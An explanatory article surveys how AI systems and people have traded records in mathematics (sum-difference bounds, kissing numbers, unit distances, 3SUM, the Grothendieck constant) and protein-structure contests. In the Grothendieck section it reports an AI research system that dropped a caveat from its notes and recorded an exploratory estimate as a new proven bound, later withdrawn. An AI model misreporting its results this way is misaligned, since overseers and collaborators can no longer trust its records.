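The programming contests also suit AI because a computer can score each attempt. An agent that makes 20 calls a minute can discard nearly everything it writes and keep the best-scoring program. ARC-AGI-3 does not show a model its score, but it does show when the model reaches a new level, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Research tasks without automatic scoring provide much less of this feedback, so it would be risky to extrapolate from a twelve-month interval at AtCoder to research.

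## Mathematical records set by AI and then improved by people

Some research problems come with an automatic score. When mathematicians cannot calculate a quantity exactly, they can often use an example to prove a lower bound, a value that the quantity must equal or exceed. A better example raises the bound, and a computer can check the example whether a person or an AI system found it.

On 14 May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system designed for problems like these. A language model writes programs that search for examples, and the system scores the results and develops the best programs further. AlphaEvolve broke several published records. Within eight days of the announcement, one person had beaten one of these new records with a search that took less than a second.

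### Sums and differences

Take two sets of whole numbers, A and B. A + B is the set of all sums of a number from A and a number from B, and A − B is the set of all differences. The problem asks how many differences there can be when there are few sums. More exactly, it asks for the largest exponent θ for which arbitrarily large sets exist with

|A + B| ≤ K|A| and |A − B| ≥ c|A + B|^θ,

where the bars count the elements of a set and c depends only on K. In 2007 Katalin Gyarmati, François Hennecart and Imre Ruzsa showed that θ is at most 4/3. They also showed that any finite set U of non-negative whole numbers that includes zero gives a lower bound:

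θ ≥ 1 + ln(|U − U| / |U + U|) / ln(2 max(U) + 1).

For U = {0, 1, 3}, there are six sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and seven differences (the whole numbers from −3 to 3). The largest element is 3, so the bound is 1 + ln(7/6)/ln 7, or about 1.079. A good U has many more differences than sums but no very large element.

Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa reached 1.14465 with a set of about 30,000 numbers, built by a recipe. AlphaEvolve searched without a recipe and found a set of 54,265 numbers that gives 1.1584. Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, went back to the old recipe, which has two steps:

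1. List every sequence of m whole numbers, none of them negative, that add up to at most L.
2. Read each sequence as the digits of a single number, in a base so large that adding or subtracting two of these numbers never carries from one digit to the next.

With m = 2 and L = 1, the sequences are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). In base 3 they become 0, 1 and 3, the set in the example.

In the old recipe, a single digit could be as large as L, so the base had to be about 2L. But the digits average at most L/m, and large ones are rare. Robert Gerbicz therefore allowed no digit above B, which let him use base 2B + 1. With L = 64 and B = 5, each extra digit multiplies the size of the numbers by 11 instead of about 128. For the same number of digits, this roughly halves the denominator in the formula.

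He also worked out formulas for the number of sums and differences, so he never had to list the set. With L fixed at 64, he tried every m up to 128 and every cap up to 7, or 896 combinations. This search took under a second on one processor core and found a bound of 1.162997, which already beat AlphaEvolve's. He then raised L to 65,536 and confirmed a bound of 1.173050 with about 15 hours of exact arithmetic. That set has more than 10⁴³⁵⁴⁶ elements, too many for any computer to list.

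A larger set doesn't necessarily give a better value. One of Gerbicz's examples, with m = 4, L = 8 and B = 3, has 221 elements but gives only 1.0136, which is worse than the value from {0, 1, 3}. In his searches, the best values came with a cap of 5 and m about a quarter larger than L.

Gerbicz expected that a larger L would add less than 0.0001. Zheng (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets*, let m and L grow without limit and got 1.173077. This was still the best bound listed in April 2026 in an online table of records, *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*. According to the table, bounds from the formula can never exceed 1.25, so reaching 4/3 would require another method.

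Tao, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve result, advised against treating this as a contest. He thought the strength of such a system was that it could scan many problems for places where the published record is weak, and experts could then concentrate on those. AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication is an example. It tried 54 sizes of matrix, matched the best known method for 38 and improved on it for 14, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). Its method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers needed 48 multiplications. The previous best, 49, came from applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaTensor had worked on the same problem.

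The 2007 bound had stood for 18 years, although Gerbicz's small search could have beaten it at any time, so probably few people had tried. His win is good evidence that AlphaEvolve had missed something simple, but AlphaEvolve may also have been the reason he looked for a better bound.

### A different exponent, settled by an AI

In July 2026, *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* (Lin and Li, 2026) determined an exponent other than θ, which remains somewhere between 1.173077 and 4/3. Lin and Li study how far the sums of a single set A can outnumber its differences. Let σ = |A + A|/|A| and δ = |A − A|/|A|, and let c be the smallest exponent such that σ ≤ δ^c for every A. Mathematicians already knew that an exponent of 2 was large enough, and Lin and Li prove that no smaller exponent works.

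Hyra, an AI research agent from the Chinese company Tencent, found the construction in a run of about 24 hours. Lin and Li checked the construction and its proof, corrected the explanation and wrote up the argument themselves. At first they had the agent submit explicit lists of numbers for scoring. Computer memory limited the size of these sets, and the best value the agent found was about 1.21. They then let it propose constructions and arguments in words, judged by another AI model, and it found a family of sets whose values approach 2. Gerbicz had also reached a better value by describing a set with a formula instead of listing it.

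AlphaEvolve, one of Hyra's predecessors on this problem, reached 1.1219 in 2025. This was below the 1.1259 that David Penman and Matthew Wells had reached in 2013, but it looked like a record because AlphaEvolve's developers compared it with a value of 1.0598 from 1973.

### Kissing numbers and symmetry

The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch another sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, as with six coins around a seventh, and in three dimensions it is 12. Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed in 1694 whether a 13th ball would fit, and the first accepted proof that it won't dates from 1953, according to MathWorld's *Kissing Number*. Mathematicians know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24. In other dimensions, they look for larger arrangements. A computer can check an arrangement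 by confirming that the lines from the centre to the touching points are all at least 60 degrees apart.

Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University in Finland, raised three of the lower bounds in *Highly symmetric lines* (2022).

| Dimension | Earlier record | Ganzhinov, 2022 | AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Record in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 510 | – | 510 |
| 11 | 582 | 592 | 593 | 604 |
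| 14 | 1,606 | 1,932 | – | 1,932 |

He considered only very symmetric arrangements. He took a group of rotations and reflections, applied all of them to one starting vector, and used the results as the touching points. In the plane, for example, rotating one coin by multiples of 60 degrees gives all six. Every point in such a set has the same surroundings, so he only had to check the angles from one of them. For a set of 1,512 vectors in dimension 14, that meant 1,511 checks instead of more than a million. He also required part of the group to leave the line through the starting vector in place, which left few lines to try.

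He then looked for room to add more vectors. Adding 252 from a second symmetric set brought the total to 1,764, already well above the old record, and his best arrangement has 1,932.

Ganzhinov published his kissing number bounds almost three years before AlphaEvolve appeared. AlphaEvolve then beat his record of 592 in dimension 11 by one sphere, but it has no published improvement on his bounds in the other two dimensions. The dates therefore don't support the claim in *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, an October 2025 announcement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, that he bested AI in finding these bounds.

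Ganzhinov told HIIT he believed the bound in dimension 11 could go "well beyond 600", and his supervisor thought he might still retake the record. AI agents got past 600 first, working on EinsteinArena, a website where agents post solutions to open problems and discuss them. Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026) dates the breakthrough to 8 April 2026, when one agent submitted an arrangement whose spheres overlapped very slightly.

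*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes what followed. Another agent reduced the overlap to almost nothing. It found that nearly all the numbers describing the angles were close to whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact arrangement of 594 spheres. The same technique produced arrangements of up to 600 spheres. An agent then found that all these arrangements shared 496 vectors, and a search for others with a similar structure reached 604 spheres by 11 April. The people who ran the site had to rewrite its checking program overnight because ordinary computer arithmetic was too imprecise to distinguish valid arrangements from invalid ones.

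### Moving part of an AI's arrangement

People did improve on an AI's records in higher dimensions. *Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced PackingStar, an AI system that treats the problem as a game in which two players fill in a table of angles. PackingStar set records in dimensions 25 to 31, and Takhanov and Yun improved all seven in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026).

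Their argument for dimension 25 is short. Think of the 25th direction as height.

1. The best arrangement in 24 dimensions has 196,560 vectors. Place them all at height zero.
2. PackingStar chose 496 of these, spaced well apart, and replaced each with two copies, one raised to a height of about 0.577 and one lowered by the same amount. That made 197,056.
3. Rustem Takhanov and Stanislav Yun changed the height to exactly 0.5. The two copies of each vector are now exactly 60 degrees apart, which is the least the rules allow.
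4. The point straight up and the point straight down are also exactly 60 degrees from the nearest copies, so both can join the arrangement. The total is 197,058.

A greater height would leave no room for the two new points, and a smaller one would bring the copies too close together.

For dimensions 26 to 29, they noticed that the vectors PackingStar had moved or added never touch the ones it left in place, so the moved and added vectors can turn slightly together as one rigid block. Standard optimisation software then found a turn that opened a gap for another sphere. In dimension 26, this search adjusts 350 numbers, instead of the nearly five million needed to move each sphere separately.

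The gains were tiny, at most four spheres in about 238,000, and at least two of the seven records were soon beaten. Later in September, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported new bounds in 19 different dimensions in *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions*. The bounds came from Qiushi Engine, a system of AI agents at Zhejiang University in China. It reached 197,580 in dimension 25 and 201,567 in dimension 27. Each beat the best public value by one, so others had already passed Takhanov and Yun in those dimensions. In dimension 25, Qiushi Engine used the same kind of freedom as Takhanov and Yun when it moved a whole layer of 552 points without changing the distances within the layer, which made room for one more point.

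Symmetry can also make an improvement harder to find. In dimension 12, the record was 840 points until Takhanov, Yun and a colleague found an arrangement of 841. According to *A quaternionic construction behind 841-point kissing arrangement in R^12* (2026), the new arrangement is close to a very symmetric arrangement of 840. Of those 840 points, 816 have shifted only slightly, and the other 24 have moved further to make room for the extra one.

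### When optimisation software does the work

Some records have changed hands mainly through more or better numerical search. One example is the second autocorrelation inequality. Suppose we draw two numbers independently from the same distribution and add them. The goal is to choose that distribution so that the distribution of the sum is as flat as possible. If g is the density of the sum, the score is the integral of g² divided by the highest value of g. The score cannot exceed 1, and it would equal 1 only if g were perfectly flat. If the two numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, their sum has a triangular distribution, which scores about 0.667.

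To find better distributions, people and AI systems divide a starting distribution into thousands of steps and have a computer adjust the height of each step. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve raised the record from 0.88922 to 0.8962 in May 2025. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) reports that people then reached 0.9414 and that a later version of AlphaEvolve retook the record with 0.9610. It also notes that the search programs behind such records often run for hours.

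In 2026 agents on EinsteinArena reached 0.9626, partly by increasing the number of steps from 50,000 to 400,000. A student gave one of these agents, ClaudeExplorer, suggestions while it wrote the code. Using more steps required no new mathematical idea. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a paper on AlphaEvolve by Tao and three colleagues, had predicted that theory, traditional numerical methods or better use of AlphaEvolve itself would improve many of its records.

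### Who holds the records

| Problem | AI record | Human improvement | Latest reported record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-difference exponent | 1.1584, AlphaEvolve | 1.173050, Gerbicz | 1.173077, Zheng |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962, AlphaEvolve | 0.9414 | 0.9626, EinsteinArena agents |
| Kissing number, dimension 25 | 197,056, PackingStar | 197,058, Takhanov and Yun | 197,580, Qiushi Engine |
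| Kissing number, dimension 27 | 200,044, PackingStar | 200,046, Takhanov and Yun | 201,567, Qiushi Engine |

On some problems, the next result after an AI's came from another AI. The cap set problem is to find the largest set of points, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lie on a line. In 2023, DeepMind's FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve, found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions. *X-evolve* (2025) reports three different sets of that size, found by another AI method.

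It is getting harder to say whether a person or an AI holds a kissing number record in the highest dimensions. Kamenetsky's *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026) beat all seven of Qiushi Engine's bounds in dimensions 49 to 55 about five weeks after they appeared. It uses a standard method that builds an arrangement greedily and then tries swapping pieces. According to MathWorld, an AI agent wrote and ran the search and the checking program, and Kamenetsky checked the code. This makes him a centaur, though it is unclear how much of the improvement was his idea.

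People's records have lasted better in lower dimensions. In August 2026 MathWorld still listed Ganzhinov's bounds of 510 and 1,932, along with bounds that Henry Cohn and Anqi Li had found in dimensions 17, 18, 20 and 21. Cohn and Li started from an unusual arrangement in dimension 16 that was the same size as the standard one but left more room to build on. Nobody has published a count of failed AI attempts in these dimensions, so the records may have lasted because they are hard to beat or because less computing has gone into beating them.

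## What people added to proofs by AI and automated provers

When an AI finds a larger kissing arrangement, people have a number of spheres to beat, but a proof that settles a conjecture sets no such target. People have still improved on AI proofs by shortening them, sharpening their conclusions and using their ideas on other problems. In one case people told an AI what to try to prove, and in another they answered questions that automated provers could not.

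### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, out of n points in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing has about 2n such pairs. A finer grid can have more because its points can be one unit apart in more directions. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) gives the example of a 23-by-23 grid with a spacing of 1/√5. Moving two points across and one up covers a distance of exactly 1, as do similar moves in three other directions. The grid's 529 points have 1,848 pairs at distance one, compared with 1,012 at unit spacing.

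Erdős showed that a well-chosen grid eventually beats any fixed multiple of n, but only just. He conjectured that for large n no arrangement could reach n^(1+δ) pairs with a fixed δ above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong with a construction that works roughly like this:

1. The points of a square grid correspond to the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with richer number systems, whose members form a grid in many dimensions.
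2. It projected that grid onto the plane. In a suitable number system, a great many steps of the high-dimensional grid become steps of length exactly one.
3. It let the number of dimensions grow. Each extra dimension multiplies the number of points by a roughly constant factor, and the number of unit steps from each point by another. The number of pairs therefore grows like a fixed power of n that is larger than 1.

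Number theorists already knew how to build an endless sequence of such systems without their complexity growing too fast. Thomas Bloom, one of the nine mathematicians behind the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, thinks people missed the construction because it was unlikely that someone would know this number theory, spend a long time on the problem, and seriously try to disprove something Erdős believed.

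OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its announcement that the proof gave no value for δ. The nine mathematicians simplified the argument and got a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. At that value, the number of points n would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for the extra factor n^δ to reach 2. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, then proved the result with δ = 0.014114. With this δ, the factor reaches 2 at about 2 × 10²¹ points, ignoring constants.

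Will Sawin kept the model's strategy and tightened every part of the argument. The construction gets unit steps from small prime numbers that split into further factors in the larger number system. Earlier versions required the chosen primes to split completely. Sawin accepted primes that split only partially, which is much easier to arrange, so he could use more of them. The proof also sorts candidate steps into classes and keeps the fullest class. Sawin sorted them into fewer classes, which leaves more steps in the fullest one.

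Sawin wrote that his result was probably far from the best possible and suggested searching for better parameters by computer. Others did so at once. The blog post *Improving the lower bound for the unit distance problem* (21 May 2026) used GPT-5.5 Pro to reach an exponent of 1.03172. According to the online table of records *Erdős unit distance exponent*, a mathematician named Naslund, also working with ChatGPT, had reached 1.03467 by about 24 May. He combined another contributor's refinement with three improvements to Sawin's argument and then chose the primes again.

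| Exponent | Source | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1, no value given | OpenAI's model | May |
| 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸ | Alon and colleagues | May |
| 1.014114 | Sawin | May |
| 1.03467 | Naslund with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | May |
| Above 1.036 | Contributors to the website MathOverflow | June |

Emmerich, who is not a number theorist, treated the choice of parameters as an ordinary optimisation problem. He left one of Sawin's two sets of primes unchanged and raised the exponent to 1.0152 with a search that took under ten minutes on an ordinary computer. Enlarging that set raised it to 1.031. Sawin's value was the record for only about a day, although all these improvements started from his argument.

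### Sums and products

Bloom and Sawin soon used number systems of growing dimension on another of Erdős's conjectures. Take the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Adding any two of them (or one to itself) gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying them gives 42 different products. The first ten powers of two give 19 products and 55 sums. Erdős conjectured that one of the two must always be large. If A + A is the set of sums, AA the set of products, and the bars count elements, then for large sets

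max(|A + A|, |AA|) ≥ |A|^(2−ε)

for every ε above zero. Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, disproved this for sets of real numbers.

They build A by multiplying every member of one set, P, by every member of another, G. P is a box of integers in a number system with d dimensions. G is a box of units, which are integers in the system whose reciprocals are also integers in it. The ordinary whole numbers have only two units, 1 and −1, but a system with many dimensions has many.

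- Multiplying two units from G gives another unit from a slightly larger box, so many products coincide. With boxes of the right size, |AA| is at most |A|² divided by 2^d.
- The units in G are not very large, so A still fits into a moderate box. This keeps |A + A| below C^d times |A|, for a constant C.
- The size of A also grows exponentially with d, so dividing by 2^d lowers the exponent by a fixed amount.

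Mathematicians already knew the one-dimensional version, which multiplies an interval by a geometric progression, but it saves only a logarithmic factor. The new saving is still tiny, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.99999913 by the paper's rough calculation.

OpenAI's disproof inspired the four mathematicians to try number systems of high dimension again. Early on, they discussed their ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested one lemma, a short argument that replaced a more complicated published result. The main ideas and the rest of the proof were their own. It is unclear whether any AI had missed this result. OpenAI had tested its model on a collection of Erdős's problems, but its announcement does not say whether this was one of them.

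The conjecture remains open for whole numbers, the case that interested Erdős most. Lemley and Chew proved in *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) that sets built this way obey the conjecture if the number system stays fixed. The construction works only when the number of dimensions grows with the set, so it can't settle the whole-number case.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

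In the 3SUM problem, a program must decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points takes about n³. Computer scientists had failed for decades to lower either exponent, and many came to assume it was impossible. They then proved that a faster method for any of various other problems would also give a faster method for one of these two, and took this as evidence that the other problems were hard too.

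An Anthropic employee asked an internal research model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, writing 16 million tokens (short pieces of text) in the session with no human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with two specialists in September 2026. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents it in a new form.

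1. Known conversions turn both problems into a question about sets: for a long list of pairs of sets, how many elements does each pair share? If the sets form the rows of one matrix and the columns of another, each answer is an entry in the product of the two matrices.
2. The matrices are thin, with N rows but only D columns, or the reverse. Working out the wanted entries one at a time takes about N²√D operations, and a fast method for the whole product takes about N².
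3. That fast method, which Don Coppersmith published in 1982, splits the matrices again and again until only small multiplications remain. The new algorithm skips every branch that no wanted entry needs.
4. Each wanted entry has one small multiplication to itself and shares the others with many entries. The total comes to about N² divided by D^0.063, which is less than one operation for each entry of the full product.

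Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had already tried to skip branches this way with other formulas for splitting the matrices, and failed. Coppersmith's method uses a formula from Arnold Schönhage, which has a pattern that makes the skipping work. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had the right general idea, and the model found a setting in which it succeeds.

The core of the published algorithm is essentially the model's. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explained it without the field's specialised language and changed its numerical settings. They replaced the model's conversion with published ones, which tie the result more closely to other problems. They also developed a version that prepares the matrices in advance and then answers questions about single entries as they arrive, and used it to refute three more conjectures for very thin matrices. Anthropic then had a model verify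 the main results in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. The algorithm's value is theoretical, because for a billion numbers an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, and the fixed overheads are enormous. The speed-up extends to other problems largely through the earlier conversions, which people had devised to show that problems were hard.

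A second pair of researchers, Karingula and Lovett (2026), simplified the proof further within the same month in *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*. In their version, each entry is the sum of six shared multiplications minus one private one. Their exponents are weaker because they aimed for simplicity. They directed a large group of AI agents to look for simpler arguments, then refined the proof with ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

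### The Grothendieck constant

The Grothendieck constant measures how far the answer to an easy version of a hard problem can exceed the true answer. The hard problem is to assign a sign, +1 or −1, to each row and column of a table of numbers, multiply each entry by the signs of its row and column, and make the total as large as possible. The easy version replaces the signs with arrows of length one, in any number of dimensions, and multiplies each entry by the cosine of the angle between its row's arrow and its column's arrow.

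For the table with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the best signs give 2 and the best arrows give 2√2, a ratio of about 1.41. The constant, K, is the smallest number that this ratio never exceeds for any table. At the start of 2026, mathematicians knew only that K lay between about 1.677 and 1.782.

*Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (Li, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that worked on the problem from 16 June to 24 July 2026. A reasoning model did the mathematics and a coding agent ran the computations. The reasoning model cost about $5,400 over some 240 sessions. The human operators steered the work by adding about 40 entries to a file of instructions.

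At first the system tried to lower the upper limit on K by looking for better ways to turn arrows back into signs. By session 17 it had tried six different approaches, and all of them had failed for the same reason. It responded by starting a seventh. The operators then intervened three times:

1. In session 18 they told the system to stop looking for a way around the obstacle and to prove that there was none. By a theorem of Assaf Naor and Oded Regev, a limit on how well every such method can do gives a lower bound for K.
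2. The system proved a limit for methods in two dimensions and then spent many sessions failing to extend it. The operators told it to leave the two-dimensional case and work only on theory. In session 56 it described each method by two numbers, b₁ and b₃, and looked for an inequality that stays true when methods are averaged. This removed the difficulty.
3. The system now had a whole family of possible inequalities and wanted to go for the strongest. The operators told it to finish one proof first.

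The inequality it proved is

b₃ ≥ 2b₁ − 11/6,

which gives K ≥ 6π/11, or about 1.7136. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, give the full proof along with a new upper bound of about 1.7818, which came out of earlier conversations with GPT-5.5 Pro. Together the two bounds show that the first decimal of K is 7.

The first intervention contained no new mathematics. The link between a limit on all methods and a lower bound was already in the initial instructions, and the system had gathered the evidence without connecting the two. This is a well-documented case of people redirecting an AI that was stuck. But nobody ran the system without the operators, so we can't tell whether or when it would have changed course by itself.

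People also had to help the system keep accurate records. In session 4 it built a quick way to estimate scores, with a warning that the scores were safe only for exploration. The system lost the warning as it rewrote its notes, and by session 44 it had recorded one of these scores as a new upper bound. A later machine test exposed the mistake, and the bound was withdrawn. The system later raised its own lower bound to 1.7415, but Li and colleagues present only 6π/11 as a theorem because they have checked that proof themselves.

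AI has improved the bound on this constant less when it only tightened an existing argument. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), an AI agent sharpened one estimate in an older human proof. The resulting upper bound is 10⁻¹⁷ below the one Jean-Louis Krivine proved in 1977, while the August bound is more than 3 × 10⁻⁴ below Krivine's.

### Laws that automated provers could not settle

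An automated prover derives one statement from another by fixed logical rules, usually without a language model. In *The Equational Theories Project*, Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) combined such programs with human work to study magmas, which are sets with an operation that combines any two elements into a single element of the set. They took the 4,694 simplest laws that such an operation can obey and set out to determine, for each of the 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws, whether the first implies the second.

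Rock-paper-scissors shows that a commutative operation need not be associative. Let the operation return the winner of two throws. It is commutative because the order of the throws doesn't matter. It is not associative because the grouping does matter. If rock meets paper first and the winner meets scissors, the result is scissors. If paper meets scissors first and the winner meets rock, the result is rock. A computer can find a three-element counterexample like this one almost at once.

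Some implications hold in every finite magma and fail only in an infinite one. This is possible because some facts about finite sets are false for infinite ones. For example, a rule that sends each member of a finite set to a member of the same set, and never sends two to the same one, must reach every member, but adding 1 to every whole number from zero upwards never gives zero. For such implications, a program that tries larger and larger finite tables will search forever without finding a counterexample, and a prover cannot find a derivation because none exists. People had to invent infinite magmas for these cases, and they discovered several new constructions during the project.

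The project's participants answered every question and checked all the answers in Lean. People and provers worked on the same questions, and people settled some that the provers could not. These failures show a limit of programs that, like the provers, search by fixed rules. The project finished before the AI proofs of 2026, so it does not show that the models behind those proofs would have failed on the same questions.

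### An answer from 1977

A person can also find that an AI's seemingly new result was already known. Erdős's problem 333 briefly looked like the first of his problems that an AI had solved before any human. Then a user found that a 1977 paper had anticipated the solution. This meant the AI was not the first to solve the problem, but it did not reveal an error in the AI's argument.

Finding the old paper took knowledge of the literature, or patience in searching it, more than new mathematics. But it matters for the record, because if nobody had looked, problem 333 would count as evidence that AI could solve a problem that people had not.

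### Results that needed little human mathematics

In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. They found the proof on 18 October and had a Lean version the next day. OpenAI published both on 26 October. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle around, and the result implies it in every dimension. People had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

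*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when people resolved fewer than one a year on average and at most four in any year. The count does not separate the human share from the AI share in each solution.

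The same post bears on an argument that Timothy Gowers made in May, in his part of the paper by Alon and colleagues. Gowers was relieved to learn that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it. He thought a program might find a counterexample by trying many things, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea. He suggested measuring the difficulty of a proof by the length of the shortest list of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample, and he guessed that the whole list would be fairly short.

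Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI solutions, compared with a quarter of human solutions over the past decade, so counterexamples do not explain the results that followed. Gowers's broader idea, that AI does best where a short list of hints would be enough, could still be right, but nobody has measured how many hints the newer proofs would need.

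### Extending an idea and beating it

Sawin proved a stronger theorem than OpenAI's model did, but the model had only needed to settle the conjecture, which any δ above zero does. Improving the exponent was a new task, and to find out whether Sawin beat the model at it, someone would have had to ask the model for the largest exponent it could prove. Gerbicz did beat an AI at the task it was working on, because AlphaEvolve was searching for the largest sum-difference bound it could find when it missed the simple construction that he found.

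The operators in the Grothendieck case have a better claim to have found something the AI missed, because the system already had the goal and the evidence. But the system then did nearly all the mathematics, and credit for the lower bound goes to the team. Alman and Vassilevska Williams made an algorithm clearer and more widely useful after the model had broken the barrier that had stopped them.

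OpenAI's model extended other people's ideas too. Alon and colleagues trace the main ingredients of its proof to work by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, and by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Nobody would say the model beat these mathematicians, who had been working on different problems. By the same standard, Bloom and colleagues did not beat the model when they used its idea to disprove the sum-product conjecture.

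## Proteins and RNA: blind prediction tests and design contests

In protein science, people and programs attempt the same problem at the same time, before anyone has published the answer, whereas the mathematicians who built on AI proofs usually worked on a slightly different problem from the AI's. Every two years since 1994, research groups in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have predicted molecular shapes that laboratories are about to publish. In 2024 the best groups beat the standard version of AlphaFold, the leading prediction program, on complexes of several proteins, though most of the groups that beat it were running AlphaFold themselves. Teams of human experts also took the first three places on RNA.

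### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, can fold too. Laboratories determine these shapes with X-rays or electron microscopes, which can take months or years. CASP's organisers ask laboratories for the sequences of molecules whose structures they have nearly solved and pass them to the entrants, who submit up to five predicted structures for each. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory's structure. In 2024 the assessors dropped one RNA prediction by the group GeneSilico, which had told them it had experimental data on the target.

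Some entrants are servers, programs that return their models automatically, usually within about three days. Human groups get longer and may read papers about a molecule, inspect their models and change their method from one target to the next. Midway through the 2026 round, CASP (2026) had registered 195 human groups and 74 servers.

AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, lines up a protein's sequence with related sequences from other organisms. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 predicted the structures of most single proteins with near-experimental accuracy at CASP in 2020. AlphaFold-Multimer extended the method to protein complexes, and AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also handles RNA, DNA and small molecules.

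In the 2024 round, CASP16, most groups that predicted complexes used AlphaFold-Multimer, AlphaFold 3 or both, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). Most of the "human" groups were therefore people working with AI. When one of them beat AlphaFold, it did so by using AlphaFold with its own additions and often far more computing. DeepMind did not enter. The AlphaFold 3 results used for comparison came from Arne Elofsson's research group, which submitted predictions from DeepMind's public website.

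### Single proteins and complexes

People can now add little to structure predictions for single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* calls the problem nearly solved for domains, the compact units that make up a protein, because the entrants missed no folds. The remaining difficulties include irregular stretches of the chain and parts that change shape when another chain binds.

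Complexes are harder to predict. Entrants produced at least one successful model for 31 per cent of the complexes in 2020 and for 90 per cent in 2022, when AlphaFold-Multimer was available. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the organisers' overview of CASP16, finds a smaller gain since then and concludes that predictions still fall short of experimental accuracy. In the main phase of CASP16, 87 groups submitted 13,644 models of 40 complexes. Even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy.

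These groups beat AlphaFold's default results partly by giving it better inputs. About half of all groups tried to collect a larger or better set of related sequences than AlphaFold-Multimer finds on its own, and they scored higher than the rest.

Giving AlphaFold less of the protein could also help. One target was a large human protein, LRRK2, bound to a smaller one that regulates it. The Yang lab modelled only amino acids 861 to 1014 of LRRK2, the part that touches the smaller protein. Two of the lab's entries scored above 0.7 on DockQ, which rates from 0 to 1 how accurately a model shows where the chains meet. Across all groups, 95 per cent of models scored 0.4 or less. The lab's scores for the complex as a whole were below average because most of LRRK2 was missing. This was a good idea that needed no extra computing power for each model. But the lab refined its choice of segments over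 repeated runs, and a program could probably do that too.

Another target was a nine-chain viral complex. Only the Kihara lab predicted its contacts accurately, by weaving the ends of six chains into a single sheet. Both the lab's automatic server and its human entry did this, so the success probably came from the lab's general method and not from someone inspecting this target.

Groups that build on AlphaFold can also repeat its mistakes. An enzyme from the bacterium that causes Lyme disease has a large hollow in the middle, which may trap the molecules it cuts up. AlphaFold tends to predict compact shapes, and most of the groups' models left out the hollow too. Another target was a viral spike protein with an open and a closed form. Most models submitted for the closed form looked like the open one.

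Nobody solved the target with the most chains, a triangular complex of 27. The Kihara lab came closest. Its model had the right outline but the wrong contacts, so it twisted in the opposite direction.

### Insight and computing power

AlphaFold's output depends partly on a random starting number, so running it again can give a different model. Extra runs help only if someone can pick out a good result. Suppose one model in 50 is right. Five runs have about a 10 per cent chance of producing a right one, and 1,000 runs are almost certain to. But a group that picks a model at random will still be right only one time in 50.

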